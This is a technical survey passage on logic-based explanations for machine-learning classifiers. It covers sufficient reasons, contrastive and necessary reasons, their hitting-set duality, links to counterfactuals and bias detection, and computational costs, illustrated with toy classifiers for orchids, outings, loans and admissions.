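*From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines one kind of feature set to answer "why?" and another to answer "why not?" Let v be the instance, vⱼ its value for feature j, and c its class.

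- A *sufficient reason*, or AXp, is a subset-minimal set X of features such that **for every** input x, if xⱼ = vⱼ for all j in X, then x has class c.
- A *CXp* is a subset-minimal set Y of features such that **there is** an input x with xⱼ = vⱼ for all j outside Y, and x does not have class c.

If we hold the features in a sufficient reason at their actual values, no change to the other features can alter the class, but some change can if we release any one of the held features. For a CXp, some change to its features alters the class while all other features keep their actual values, but no change does if we also hold any one feature in the CXp.

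A CXp lists features but not the values they should take. Darwiche and Ji derive the same sets in a different way and call them "necessary reasons", a phrase with several logical meanings.

### How each kind determines the other

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, use a toy classifier that recognises Cattleya orchids. It says yes if a plant is sympodial (each new shoot grows from the base of the last) and is also either fragrant or both large-flowered and one- or two-leaved. For a plant with all four features, the explanations are:

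- **Sufficient reasons:** {fragrance, growth} and {leaves, flower size, growth}
- **CXps:** {growth}, {fragrance, leaves} and {fragrance, flower size}

Each sufficient reason is a minimal hitting set of the CXps, which means that it shares a feature with every CXp, but would no longer do so if we removed any of its features. The CXps are also the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that this holds for every instance of every classifier. They derive it from a theorem about diagnosing faulty systems that Raymond Reiter published in the 1980s, but there is also a short direct proof. A set of features is *fixing* if holding its features fixed guarantees the class, and *changing* if altering only its features can change the class. Sufficient reasons are the subset-minimal fixing sets, and CXps are the subset-minimal changing sets.

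1. A set is fixing exactly when the features outside it are not changing. Both mean that no input of another class agrees with the instance on the whole set.
2. Every fixing set shares a feature with every CXp. Otherwise we could alter the CXp while holding the fixing set, and the class would change after all.
3. Every set that shares a feature with every CXp is fixing. If it were not, the features outside it would be changing, by step 1. We could drop features from them until only a CXp was left, and this CXp would share nothing with the set.
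4. The fixing sets are therefore exactly the sets that share a feature with every CXp, so the smallest fixing sets are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps.

Swapping "fixing" with "changing", and "CXp" with "sufficient reason", proves the other direction.

The proof assumes a finite number of features. Liu and Lorini describe a classifier with infinitely many features and an instance whose class changes if any one feature changes. No finite part of that instance guarantees its class, so it has no sufficient reason.

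CXps and sufficient reasons therefore contain the same features overall and differ only in how they group them. Each feature in a CXp is there because it belongs to some sufficient reason that contains none of the CXp's other features. A feature that forms a CXp by itself belongs to every sufficient reason.

Checking one kind against the other can also reveal mistakes, including one in the 2020 paper. Its running example is a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read an item. The person skips long items and reads short ones if the thread is new or they know the author. For a short item by a known author in a new thread, the paper gives {length, thread} as the only sufficient reason. But {length, author} is also sufficient, because the person reads short items by known authors in any thread. The CXps are {length} and {thread, author}, and their minimal hitting sets include both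 {length, thread} and {length, author}.

### The outing table and the loan rule

| Instance | Class | Sufficient reasons | CXps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (hot, climbing) | beach | {temperature} | {temperature} |
| (freezing, reading) | cinema | {temperature, activity} | {temperature} and {activity} |
| (4, 4) | refused | {income, savings} | {income} and {savings} |
| (10, 10) | accepted | {income} and {savings} | {income, savings} |

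In hot weather the recommendation is always the beach, whatever the activity, so the temperature is sufficient. If the temperature were mild, a climber would get the mountain instead. The temperature is therefore the answer to both "why?" and "why not?"

They differ for (freezing, reading). Freezing weather is not sufficient for the cinema, because a skier in freezing weather gets the mountain, and reading is not sufficient, because a reader in hot weather gets the beach. Only the two together guarantee the cinema. But each is a CXp by itself, because changing it alone can change the outcome, which is also why each is an actual cause in Halpern's sense.

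The refused applicant at (4, 4) has the same pattern, and an applicant at (10, 10) has the reverse. Either her income of 10 or her savings of 10 is enough for approval, so the bank would refuse her only if both fell.

These explanations don't depend on how far an applicant is from the threshold. All 55 refused applications have the same sufficient reason and the same two CXps, because an income of 10 or savings of 10 would have been enough for approval in every case. An applicant at (0, 0) gets the same explanations as one at (5, 4), who needed only 1 more in income or savings.

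### CXps and nearest counterfactuals

The features that a counterfactual changes always form a changing set, so they include a CXp. They may also include other features, depending on the distance measure.

Suppose the distance between two inputs is the number of features in which they differ. If the nearest input of another class differs in three features, changing fewer than three can't change the class, since that would give a nearer input. The three features are therefore a cardinality-minimal CXp. The same argument works for any number of features. Ignatiev and colleagues note the connection with research on robustness, which measures how many features must change before a classifier's output does.

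The converse holds only for the smallest CXps. The nearest plant that is not classified as a Cattleya differs from the orchid only in its growth, so a search for the nearest counterfactual never finds {fragrance, leaves}. A CXp specifies which features change but not their new values, so many counterfactuals can share one. Ten accepted applications differ from (4, 4) in a single feature, but they correspond to only two CXps.

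With Euclidean distance, the nearest accepted application is (5, 5), which changes both income and savings. The set {income, savings} is not a CXp, because changing either feature alone can be enough. Subset-minimality does not depend on the size of the change, so the pair is excluded even though changing only one feature requires a larger change.

We can remove this conflict by adding a distance limit to the definition of a CXp. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) does this by counting only inputs within a chosen distance of the instance. Within a Euclidean distance of 1.5 from (4, 4), the only accepted application is (5, 5). The only CXp is then {income, savings}, and income and savings are each a sufficient reason, which reverses the result without a limit. The hitting-set proof still holds because it doesn't depend on which inputs we allow.

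If the limit is 1, the bank refuses every application in range, so there is no CXp. The only sufficient reason is the empty set, since no feature has to be fixed to guarantee a refusal.

### CXps and counterfactual conditionals

Liu and Lorini's proof that every contrastive explanation (CXp) implies a counterfactual conditional relies on each feature having only two values. The conditional has to hold in the closest cases, which are the instances that share the most feature values with the actual one.

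If every feature in a CXp has two possible values, changing only some of these features doesn't change the class, so the change that does must flip them all. Flipping them all while keeping the other features fixed gives exactly one instance, which is the closest one in which they all differ. The conditional "if all these features had been otherwise, the class would have been different" is therefore true.

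The reverse fails in a classifier with two features, p and q, that outputs 0 if both are true and 1 otherwise. When both are true, the conditional "if both had been false, the output would have been different" holds. But {p, q} is not a CXp, because flipping either one alone changes the output. CXps and conditionals do coincide when the conditional mentions a single feature, since no smaller set of features could change the output.

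When a feature has more than two values, even a single-feature CXp may not imply the conditional. Temperature is a CXp for (freezing, reading), but it is false that if it had not been freezing, the friend would have got something other than the cinema. He would have got the beach in hot weather but the cinema again in mild weather, and both cases are one change away from the actual one.

Liu and Lorini also use CXps to test for bias. They call a decision biased if someone who differs only in protected features, such as gender, would have received a different decision. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when some CXp contains only protected features. Alice, the employed woman who rents, has the CXps {gender} and {ownership}, so her refusal is biased. A complete list of CXps would reveal this even if the lender preferred to mention only ownership. The test would not detect discrimination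 through an unprotected feature that is closely tied to gender.

### Nearest instance of the expected class

Audemard, Koriche and Marquis (2020), in *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations*, define a counterfactual explanation for a user who expected a different class. It is an instance that belongs to the expected class but not to the actual one, and differs from the original in as few features as possible. The definition explicitly excludes the actual class because their classifiers may put an instance in several classes or in none.

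In their example, three decision trees vote on whether a fruit is a grapefruit, a banana or an apple, based on whether it is sweet, green and round. A fruit with none of these features counts as a grapefruit (and also as a banana). A user who expected an apple gets two counterfactuals: a fruit that is green and round but not sweet, and one that is sweet and round but not green. Each changes two features. Changing sweetness alone or greenness alone would be enough to leave the grapefruit class, so each of these features is a CXp for "grapefruit", but neither change produces an apple.

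This definition differs from that of a CXp in three ways:

- It returns a complete instance, where a CXp is a set of features.
- It aims at a named class, where a CXp needs only a different class.
- It minimises the number of changes, where a CXp need only contain nothing superfluous.

With two classes and two values per feature, only the last difference matters. The changed features then determine the new instance, so each of these counterfactuals corresponds to one cardinality-minimal CXp. The orchid has one such counterfactual and three CXps.

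### The cost of computing explanations

A simple way to find a CXp is to release all the features, then fix them one at a time at their actual values. We keep a feature fixed if the class can still change, and release it otherwise. For (freezing, reading), we first fix the temperature. The class can still change, because skiing would lead to the mountain. Fixing the activity too would prevent any change, so we release it again. The result is the CXp {activity}. Starting with the activity would have given {temperature}.

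To find a sufficient reason, we instead start with every feature fixed and release those that are not needed. Either way, at each step we ask a solver whether some input with the same values for the fixed features has another class. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that faster methods can find a CXp with only logarithmically many of these questions. The known methods for finding a sufficient reason need at least linearly many in the worst case.

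To list *all* the sufficient reasons, their algorithm uses the hitting-set result. It repeatedly computes a minimal hitting set of the CXps found so far and checks whether this set guarantees the class. If it does, the set is a sufficient reason. If not, the algorithm uses a counterexample to find a new CXp. For (freezing, reading), it tries the empty set, then {temperature}, and then, after finding both CXps, {temperature, activity}, which is the only sufficient reason.

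How long each question takes depends on the classifier. For a decision tree, we don't need a solver. We look at each leaf with another class, list the features whose values in the instance conflict with the path to that leaf, and keep the lists that contain no other list. In the reading example, the path to the first "skip" leaf requires a long item, which gives {length}. The path to the other "skip" leaf requires a short item, an old thread and an unknown author, which gives {thread, author}.

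An instance never has more CXps than the tree has leaves, so listing them all takes polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Audemard and colleagues prove this for trees with yes/no features. There can be exponentially more sufficient reasons. With n features, an instance can have at least (3/2)^((n+1)/2) sufficient reasons even if the tree is only log₂(n + 1) levels deep. For 63 features and six levels, that is more than 430,000. One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, some of which had little in common.

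Their experiments on 90 datasets show how large the gap is for trees trained on real data. These are the medians for four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Sufficient reasons | CXps | Features per sufficient reason | Features per CXp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 16 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| Spambase (spam email) | 15,712 | 50 | 15 | 2 |
| MNIST, digits 4 and 9 | 7,392,384 | 61 | 22 | 2 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 459,258,918,095,775 | 157 | 16 | 3 |

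No applicant could read 459 trillion reasons for one decision, and a single reason chosen from so many may be unrepresentative. Considering only the shortest reasons can still leave exponentially many to choose from. Finding even one of these is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Other classifiers are harder to explain than decision trees. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) studies nine kinds of question about a classifier and its decisions. All nine can be answered in polynomial time for decision trees, but no polynomial-time method is known for any of them for decision lists or random forests. A decision list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the class. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) proves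 that finding even one sufficient reason for a list's decision is NP-hard, although people often consider such lists easy to interpret.

In practice, solvers still handled lists well. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 lists on 72 datasets, with up to 2,055 rules each. On a laptop, they found every sufficient reason and every CXp for every instance within half an hour per list. Each dataset had 16 to 72,838 sufficient reasons and 23 to 248,825 CXps. Most instances had one sufficient reason and many more CXps. The CXps averaged at most 2.8 features per instance, compared with up to 15.8 for sufficient reasons.

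Ignatiev and colleagues had found a similar pattern a year earlier for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. On German credit data, an applicant had on average 59 sufficient reasons of 7.5 features each and 67 CXps of 3.6 features each. Finding them all took 17 seconds on average and at most 193.

These counts are far below those for single decision trees, but the studies encoded their data differently. Audemard and colleagues split each numeric feature into yes/no features, one for each threshold in the tree, so the lending data had more than 1,000 features. The number of explanations therefore depends partly on how the applicants' data is encoded.

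### Neural networks and distance limits

The 2020 paper also used CXps to examine a boosted-tree classifier that separated real images of handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real image, most of the pixels highlighted by standard importance scores were CXps by themselves, so changing just one of these pixels could change the class. Many were at the edge of the image, where the generator sometimes left grey pixels that the classifier had learned to detect.

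CXps are harder to find in neural networks. By the end of 2024, Izza and Marques-Silva could find them for image networks by limiting the distance from the original input and using tools built to detect adversarial examples. These tools work because a CXp exists within that limit exactly when an adversarial example does. Izza and Marques-Silva count any input whose class changes as adversarial, even if the new class is correct. Better tools for testing robustness therefore also make CXps easier to compute.

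The experiments covered five networks that recognise digits or traffic signs, with a limit of four hours per image. A standard search using one processor for the robustness tests found no CXp in time for any image on three of the networks, and ran out of time on 20% and 35% of images for the other two. The new algorithm, SwiftCXp, splits the work among 30 processors and always finished, taking between 18 seconds and 16 minutes on average. On images that the standard search could handle, SwiftCXp was not much faster. It averaged 588 seconds compared with 611 for one digit network, and was slower for a smaller one, at 91 seconds compared with 75.

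The CXps were also much longer than those for trees and lists. For the largest digit network, they contained an average of 572 of the image's 784 pixels. They were long answers to "why not?" even though, by the formal definition, they contained nothing superfluous. The limit allowed each pixel to change only slightly, so changing the class required changing many pixels at once, just as the applicant at (4, 4) had to change both features once large changes were ruled out.

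## Naming the foil: another class, a particular class, another case

A CXp answers the question "Why this class rather than any other?", because any change of class satisfies its definition. People often ask something narrower. Someone who expected the program to recommend the mountain wants to know why it recommended the cinema instead, and may not care about the beach. Someone else may want to know why a friend got a different recommendation.

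### Any other class or a particular one

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, call ordinary CXps *basic* and distinguish them from *targeted* ones. A targeted CXp is a subset-minimal set of features such that some change to them alone produces the class that the asker named. With two classes there is only one possible foil, so the refused loan applicant gets the same CXps either way. With three classes the answers can differ, as the outing table shows:

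| Instance and class | Rather than any other class | Rather than a particular class |
|---|---|---|
| (freezing, reading), cinema | {temperature} and {activity} | mountain: {activity}; beach: {temperature} |
| (hot, reading), beach | {temperature} | mountain: {temperature, activity}; cinema: {temperature} |

In freezing weather, a friend who wants to read gets the cinema rather than the mountain because he does not want to ski, and rather than the beach because it is not hot. Only one of the two basic CXps is relevant to each foil.

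Naming a foil can also make the explanation longer. In hot weather, changing the temperature is enough to rule out the beach, but to get the mountain the friend's activity must change too, because readers never get the mountain. Every targeted CXp contains a basic one, since any change that reaches the foil also leaves the actual class.

Finding a targeted CXp takes the same kind of search as finding a basic one, except that we keep a feature fixed only if the foil's class is still possible.

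### Reasons for "why not the mountain?"

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues point out that the hitting-set result holds only for basic CXps. For example, the only sufficient reason for the cinema is {temperature, activity}, so the minimal hitting sets are {temperature} and {activity}, but only {activity} is a CXp for the mountain.

Darwiche and Ji solve this problem by asking why the class is *not the mountain*, rather than why it is the cinema. They build a separate complete reason for this, which is a single formula that captures all the sufficient reasons for a decision. This amounts to merging the beach and the cinema into one class, "not the mountain". The merged classifier has only two classes, so the hitting-set result applies again.

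For (freezing, reading), the complete reasons are:

- **Why not the mountain?** The friend wants to read.
- **Why not the beach?** It is freezing.
- **Why the cinema?** It is freezing and the friend wants to read.

The last formula combines the other two. This always happens, because being in one class means not being in any of the others, and Darwiche and Ji prove that the operation they use to build complete reasons distributes over "and". A full answer to "why this class?" therefore combines the answers to "why not that one?" for every other class.

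For a decision tree, their method explains the actual class by labelling the leaves of that class "true" and all others "false", then combining the labels from the bottom of the tree upwards. Explaining "not the mountain" needs only a small adjustment, which is to label the mountain leaves "false" and all others "true".

### An answer in three parts

A targeted CXp lists the features to change but not the ones that must stay the same. *Why this and not that?* includes both. Its answer to "Why P, but not Q?" consists of three formulas: θ describes the actual case, θ′ the contrasting case, and χ what they share.

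In the basic version, we have descriptions of two cases, S and S′. The first has property P but not Q, and the second has Q but not P. The formulas must meet four conditions:

1. θ and χ are true of S, and together they guarantee P without Q.
2. θ′ and χ are true of S′, and together they guarantee Q without P.
3. The three formulas are as short as possible in total, counting every occurrence of a variable.
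4. Among the shortest answers, χ is as long as possible.

Suppose there are three variables, p, q and r, each true or false. P means that exactly two are true, and Q means that exactly one is. In the first case p and q are true, and in the second only p is. One answer is:

- θ: q is true
- θ′: q is false
- χ: p is true and r is false

We need the values of all three variables to guarantee either count, so two separate explanations would mention six values. Stating the shared values of p and r only once reduces this to four, and the two cases differ only in q.

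The fourth condition is meant to move common content into χ, but it can produce strange answers. Suppose we compare today, when it is freezing and the friend wants to read, with last week, when it was mild and he wanted to climb. We treat each feature value as a true-or-false variable. The obvious answer is "freezing and reading" for today and "mild and climbing" for last week, with nothing shared. It mentions four values, and no answer is shorter. But this one is just as short:

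- θ: he wants to read
- θ′: it is mild
- χ: it is freezing or he wants to climb

Together, θ and χ imply that he wants to read and the weather is freezing, which guarantees that he goes to the cinema, while θ′ and χ imply that he wants to climb and the weather is mild, which guarantees that he goes to the mountain. The definition ranks this answer higher because its χ is longer, though people would not naturally explain the choice this way. Allowing only lists of facts, without "or", would exclude it. The paper's case studies apply this restriction when they explain a single case.

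### Four versions of the question

The framework has four main versions, which differ in what the asker provides:

| Version | The asker provides | The answer compares |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | two cases | reasons why one has P and the other has Q |
| Global contrastive explanation | two properties | everything with only P and everything with only Q |
| Counterfactual contrastive explanation | one case | a short reason for P and a short reason for Q |
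| Counterfactual difference | one case | the case and its smallest modification with Q |

The version with two cases answers what Van Bouwel and Weber call an O-contrast, and the two versions with one case answer P-contrasts. The global version does not concern any particular case. In the three-variable example, its answer is that at least two variables are true under P and at least two are false under Q, while under both at least one is true and at least one is false. (A fifth problem asks only for the shortest formula that separates P from Q.)

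A seabird example shows how the two one-case versions differ. A classifier labels a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It labels a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. A large bird with a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing is therefore a pelican, and the question is why it isn't a seagull.

- **Smallest modification:** without the pouch, and if it were small, it would be a seagull.
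- **Shortest reasons:** it is a pelican because it has a pouch. If it had no pouch, were small and had a grey wing, it would be a seagull.

The bird doesn't need a grey wing to be classified as a seagull, because its white body and webbed feet are enough. But "grey wing" is one fact and "white body and webbed feet" is two, so the definition based on the shortest reason selects the wing. Someone who wants to know what to change should therefore ask for the smallest modification instead.

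In one case study, a decision tree classifies an iris as versicolor rather than virginica. According to the formulas, the difference is that its petals are at most 1.65 cm wide, and the shared context is that they are between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long. The accompanying text wrongly gives petal length as the difference. Under the formulas, longer petals alone would not change the classification.

### The link to CXps

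For features with two values, the smallest modification of a full instance corresponds to a cardinality-minimal CXp if Q is "not P". The proof counts the values in the answer, which must include both the old and new values of each changed feature and the one value of each unchanged feature. The answer's length is therefore the number of features plus the number of changes, so the shortest answer has the fewest changes. The seabird has five features and two of them change, so the answer includes seven values.

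If Q is a particular class, the same argument gives the smallest *targeted* CXp. In the outing table, the answer to "why the cinema rather than the mountain?" for (freezing, reading) is "reading rather than skiing, given that it is freezing". The features that change are the same as in the targeted CXp, but the answer also includes their old and new values and the weather.

### What the extra computation buys

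For most of these problems, deciding whether an answer of a given length exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Solving a problem of this kind means determining whether some choice works in every one of a large number of cases. Computer scientists believe these problems are harder than NP-complete ones, where we can check a proposed answer quickly. Checking an answer here is hard because we must show that a formula guarantees the classifier's output for every input that satisfies it.

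The difficulty depends on what the asker provides. With a full instance, we can test a proposed modification by running the classifier once, so finding the smallest modification is no harder than an NP problem. The hardness proof for that version uses a partial description, such as an application with some boxes left blank, so the answer must hold however someone fills them in.

The extra computation therefore provides a guarantee on both sides of the contrast, with the shortest possible explanation. A method that needs less computation drops the requirement that the explanation be as short as possible. In 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues introduced *conjunctive counterfactual explanations*, which also have three parts: the features to change, an input with their new values, and the features to keep. Any other feature can then vary without undoing the change of class.

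For (freezing, reading), these explanations show a difference between the two foils that the CXps don't show. If the weather turns hot, the friend gets the beach whatever he wants to do, so nothing has to be kept. If he decides to ski, he gets the mountain only if it stays freezing, so the temperature has to be kept.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the minimal sets of changed features are exactly the CXps, targeted or basic. To find the features to keep, they take the changed input and compute a sufficient reason for its new class that includes all the changed features. They prove that such a reason always exists. The other features in it are the ones that have to stay the same.

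They tested the method on 3,755 predictions by tree-based models from 21 datasets. A CXp alone took 0.8 seconds on average, and the full explanation took 2.1. It changed two features on average and kept eight. By comparison, listing every closest input with another class exceeded the limit of five minutes per prediction on 428 predictions. The guarantee therefore takes little time to compute, but the user has to read about several more features.

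### Comparing two people in a knowledge base

Researchers have also compared pairs of actual cases using *description logics*, which are languages for storing general rules together with facts about individuals. In *Can You Tell the Difference?*, Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) ask why a company interviewed Alice but not Bob. The company interviews people who are qualified and have published in a journal. A person is qualified if they lead a research group or have funding. Alice leads a group, has funding and has published in a journal. Bob meets none of these conditions, though he has published elsewhere.

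Separate answers to "why Alice?" and "why not Bob?" may use different attributes. The company interviewed Alice because she has a journal publication and leads a group. It would have interviewed Bob if his publication were in a journal and he had funding. Leading a group appears only in the first answer and funding only in the second, so the reader can't compare them. A joint explanation uses the same pattern for both people: both have published, but only Alice has published in a journal, and only she has funding.

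Sometimes the missing facts contradict what we know. If leading a group were the only way to qualify, Bob would have to lead one, but he is a postdoc and the rules forbid postdocs to lead groups. Koopmann and colleagues still return an explanation in such cases, but add a *conflict set*, which here contains the fact that Bob is a postdoc. To exclude the trivial answer that the company interviewed Alice and did not interview Bob, they can allow only facts stated explicitly in the data, or prefer explanations in which the two people have more in common.

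*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) covers two kinds of foil. An *entity foil* is another individual, as in "why did the company hire Alice and not Bob?", and a *concept foil* is another category, as in "why is Bob a theorist rather than an AI expert?"

They argue that a direct translation of Lipton's difference condition into description logic is not enough. In their example, the company hires qualified people who are AI experts, and anyone who publishes in an AI field is an AI expert. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob in mathematics. The company would have hired Bob if mathematics counted as AI. A direct translation lists the reasons for hiring Alice and adds "mathematics counts as AI" as the missing fact. It leaves out that Bob publishes in mathematics, and without that the missing fact makes no sense.

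Mahmood and colleagues therefore separate what is already true of Bob from what is missing. They also remove facts that match once we swap the names, such as "Alice is qualified" and "Bob is qualified". This gives Lipton's word "corresponding" a precise meaning: two facts correspond if they differ only in the name. One remaining explanation is that Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob does not. Bob could also have become an AI expert by *working* in machine learning, but Mahmood and colleagues prefer the explanation in which he gets the job the same way as Alice.

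### Do these answers cite causes?

Lipton's difference condition requires a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen. *Why this and not that?* is partly inspired by Lipton, and its three formulas resemble his account: θ corresponds to the cause, θ′ describes what was absent, and χ holds the common history fixed. But the paper's conditions refer only to logical entailment.

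For a classifier considered by itself, this mostly does no harm, because facts about the features that guarantee a class also bring it about. Even then, a named foil can introduce features that are not causes of the fact. Take the question "why the beach rather than the mountain?" for (hot, reading):

| Definition | Answer |
|---|---|
| Targeted CXp | temperature and activity |
| Shortest reasons | hot, rather than mild and climbing (or freezing and skiing) |
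| Miller's contrastive causes | hot rather than mild; hot rather than freezing |

Reading did not affect the beach recommendation, since everyone gets the beach in hot weather. The targeted CXp includes activity only because the mountain recommendation requires a different activity. Lipton and Miller would leave reading out, because both require a cause of the fact. The version with the shortest reasons also leaves reading out of θ, but it mentions climbing or skiing because it must guarantee the mountain recommendation.

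The logical framework requires an explanation to guarantee the outcome, which is stricter than what philosophers require. In the paresis example, syphilis explains why Smith has paresis and Jones does not, but it does not guarantee paresis, so the framework could not return this explanation. This problem does not arise with a classifier, because a full instance always determines its class.

Outside a classifier, logic alone cannot distinguish causes from effects. Miller made this kind of objection to an earlier account by Kean, which also builds on Lipton but uses propositional logic rather than a logic of causality. Suppose the bank sends every refused applicant a refusal letter and every accepted applicant a contract, and the case descriptions include these documents. The letter guarantees that the bank refused the applicant, and the contract guarantees that it accepted her neighbour. "She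 got a letter and he got a contract" would then be a shorter explanation than one that mentions income and savings. To prevent this, whoever sets up the problem has to leave the decision's effects out of the descriptions, which requires knowing which facts are causes.

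## The logical meanings of "necessary"

A bank's refusal of a loan depended on the applicant's income if a different income would have got her the loan. A logician might then call her income "necessary" for the refusal, but logicians use the word in at least four ways. Let v be the instance, vⱼ its value for feature j, and c its class.

- A *necessary reason*, in Darwiche and Ji's sense, is the same thing as a CXp: a subset-minimal set Y of features such that **there is** an input x with xⱼ = vⱼ for all j outside Y, and x does not have class c.
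- A *necessary feature* is a feature that belongs to X **for every** sufficient reason X.
- A *sceptical necessary reason* is a set Y of features such that **for every** input x, if xⱼ ≠ vⱼ for all j in Y and xⱼ = vⱼ for all j outside Y, then x does not have class c.
- A *global necessary reason* is a non-empty set Y of features such that **for every** input x, if x has class c, then xⱼ = vⱼ for all j in Y.

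Amgoud and Cooper derive the sceptical and global versions from axioms. The global version is closest to the ordinary idea of a necessary condition, such as employment in Liu and Lorini's bank example.

The definitions are easiest to compare for a single feature, such as the temperature in the outing table. The temperature is a necessary reason if *some* other temperature would have changed the recommendation for the same activity. It is a sceptical necessary reason if *every* other temperature would have done so. It is a global necessary reason if no other temperature ever leads to that recommendation, whatever the activity.

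### Luna's complete reason

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) describes a program that decides on university applications. It uses five yes/no features: whether applicants passed the entrance exam, are applying for the first time, have good grades, have work experience, and come from a rich hometown. The program admits first-time applicants who passed the exam and have good grades or work experience, and repeat applicants who passed the exam and come from a rich hometown. It also admits anyone who has good grades, work experience and a rich hometown, even if they didn't pass the exam.

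Luna passed the exam, has good grades and work experience, and comes from a rich hometown, but she has applied before. The program admits her. (The name Luna is from Darwiche and Ji. Darwiche and Hirth call this applicant Scott.)

Darwiche and Hirth define the *complete reason* for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or". *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) equivalently defines it as the weakest condition that guarantees the class and combines only the instance's own values, using "and" and "or". Without the restriction to Luna's own values, the weakest condition would be the program's whole admission rule, which is the same for everyone it admits.

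To find Luna's complete reason, we first write the rule as five conditions that must all hold:

- exam or good grades
- exam or rich hometown
- exam or work experience
- first application or rich hometown
- repeat application or good grades or work experience

We then cross out anything that is not true of Luna. This is not her first application, so the fourth condition becomes simply "rich hometown". The second condition is now redundant, because a rich hometown already satisfies it. The complete reason is what remains:

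(exam or grades) **and** (exam or work) **and** hometown **and** (repeat application or grades or work)

Each of these four conditions is a *prime implicate* of the formula. This means that it follows from the formula but would no longer follow if we removed any of its parts. Darwiche and Ji define necessary reasons as the prime implicates of the complete reason, so Luna has four:

- {hometown}
- {exam, grades}
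- {exam, work}
- {repeat application, grades, work}

For example, Luna would lose her place if she had failed the exam and had poor grades, but not if only one of these were true.

The sufficient reasons are the formula's *prime implicants*, the subset-minimal combinations of Luna's values that make it true. Every combination must include the hometown. If it also includes the exam, only the last condition remains, and a repeat application, grades or work would satisfy it. If it leaves out the exam, it needs both grades and work, which also satisfy the last condition. This gives four sufficient reasons:

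- {hometown, exam, repeat application}
- {hometown, exam, grades}
- {hometown, exam, work}
- {hometown, grades, work}

Only the hometown appears in all four, so it is the only necessary feature. The exam appears in three, but Luna could have got in without it.

A feature can be necessary for one decision without being necessary for the class. Another applicant, April, differs from Luna only in being a first-time applicant and not coming from a rich hometown. The program admits her too, so coming from a rich hometown is not a global necessary reason for admission. Darwiche and Hirth prove that if a decision stays the same when a necessary feature changes, its sufficient reasons must all be new. April's are {exam, first application, grades} and {exam, first application, work}, and neither applies to Luna.

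The hometown is also a protected feature in this example, so Luna's admission is biased. Robin, a first-time applicant who otherwise matches Luna, would get in from any hometown, so Robin's admission is unbiased. But three of Robin's five sufficient reasons include the hometown. Darwiche and Hirth prove that if even one sufficient reason includes a protected feature, the program makes a biased decision about somebody. An auditor can therefore sometimes detect a biased program from an unbiased decision.

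A complete reason can be short even when it captures too many sufficient reasons to list. For decision trees, the complete reason built by Darwiche and Ji's method grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. Their tests covered 13,963 decisions by trees and related classifiers, with a limit of 60 seconds per decision. A standard method for listing all the sufficient reasons ran out of time on 2,222 decisions, while the corresponding method for necessary reasons ran out on only 19.

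### When the definitions agree

Luna's hometown is both her only necessary feature and her only necessary reason with a single member. This is no coincidence, because a feature belongs to every sufficient reason exactly when it is a CXp by itself. The hitting-set duality implies this, but Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, use an argument that gives a more direct proof:

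1. Suppose some sufficient reason leaves out feature f. Fixing all the features except f then guarantees the class, so no change to f alone can alter it. Therefore f is not a CXp.
2. Now suppose f is not a CXp. No change to f alone alters the class, so fixing all the other features guarantees it. We can drop features from this set until every remaining one is needed. The result is a sufficient reason that leaves out f.

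We can therefore identify a necessary feature without listing any sufficient reasons. We fix all the other features and check whether the class can still change. For decision trees and several other kinds of classifier, this takes polynomial time. It can be much harder to tell whether a feature belongs to *some* sufficient reason. Huang and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the class. (The loan rule is monotonic, since earning or saving more never turns an acceptance into a refusal.)

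*ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a query language for explaining classifiers, defines a necessary feature as one that belongs to every set of features that guarantees the class, whether or not the set is minimal. This is equivalent to requiring the feature to belong to every sufficient reason, or minimal set, because every set that guarantees the class contains a minimal one.

Some decisions have no necessary features. Huang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if at least two of three binary features are 1. If all three are 1, any two of them form a sufficient reason, so no feature belongs to every sufficient reason. The decision still has necessary reasons, because changing any two features changes the output.

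Necessary reasons and sceptical necessary reasons also agree when every feature has only two values. The CXps are then exactly the subset-minimal sceptical necessary reasons:

1. With two values per feature, there is only one way to change every feature in a set. The set is therefore a sceptical necessary reason exactly when flipping all its features changes the class.
2. Flipping every feature in a CXp changes the class, as in Liu and Lorini's proof about conditionals. By step 1, the CXp is a sceptical necessary reason.
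3. No proper subset of a CXp is a sceptical necessary reason, because changing only those features leaves the class as it was.
4. Conversely, take any subset-minimal sceptical necessary reason. Flipping its features changes the class, so it contains a CXp. By step 2 that CXp is also a sceptical necessary reason, so the two sets must be the same.

Luna's four necessary reasons are therefore also her subset-minimal sceptical ones. Some larger sets also qualify, but not all. She would have lost her place if both her hometown and her exam result had been different. She would have kept it if she had come from a poorer hometown and been a first-time applicant, because she would then have matched April.

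### When they diverge

The features in the outing table have three values and those in the loan rule have eleven, so the second proof applies to neither example. The table lists only the subset-minimal sceptical necessary reasons.

| Instance and class | Necessary reasons | Necessary features | Sceptical necessary reasons | Global necessary reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (hot, climbing), beach | {temperature} | temperature | {temperature} | {temperature} |
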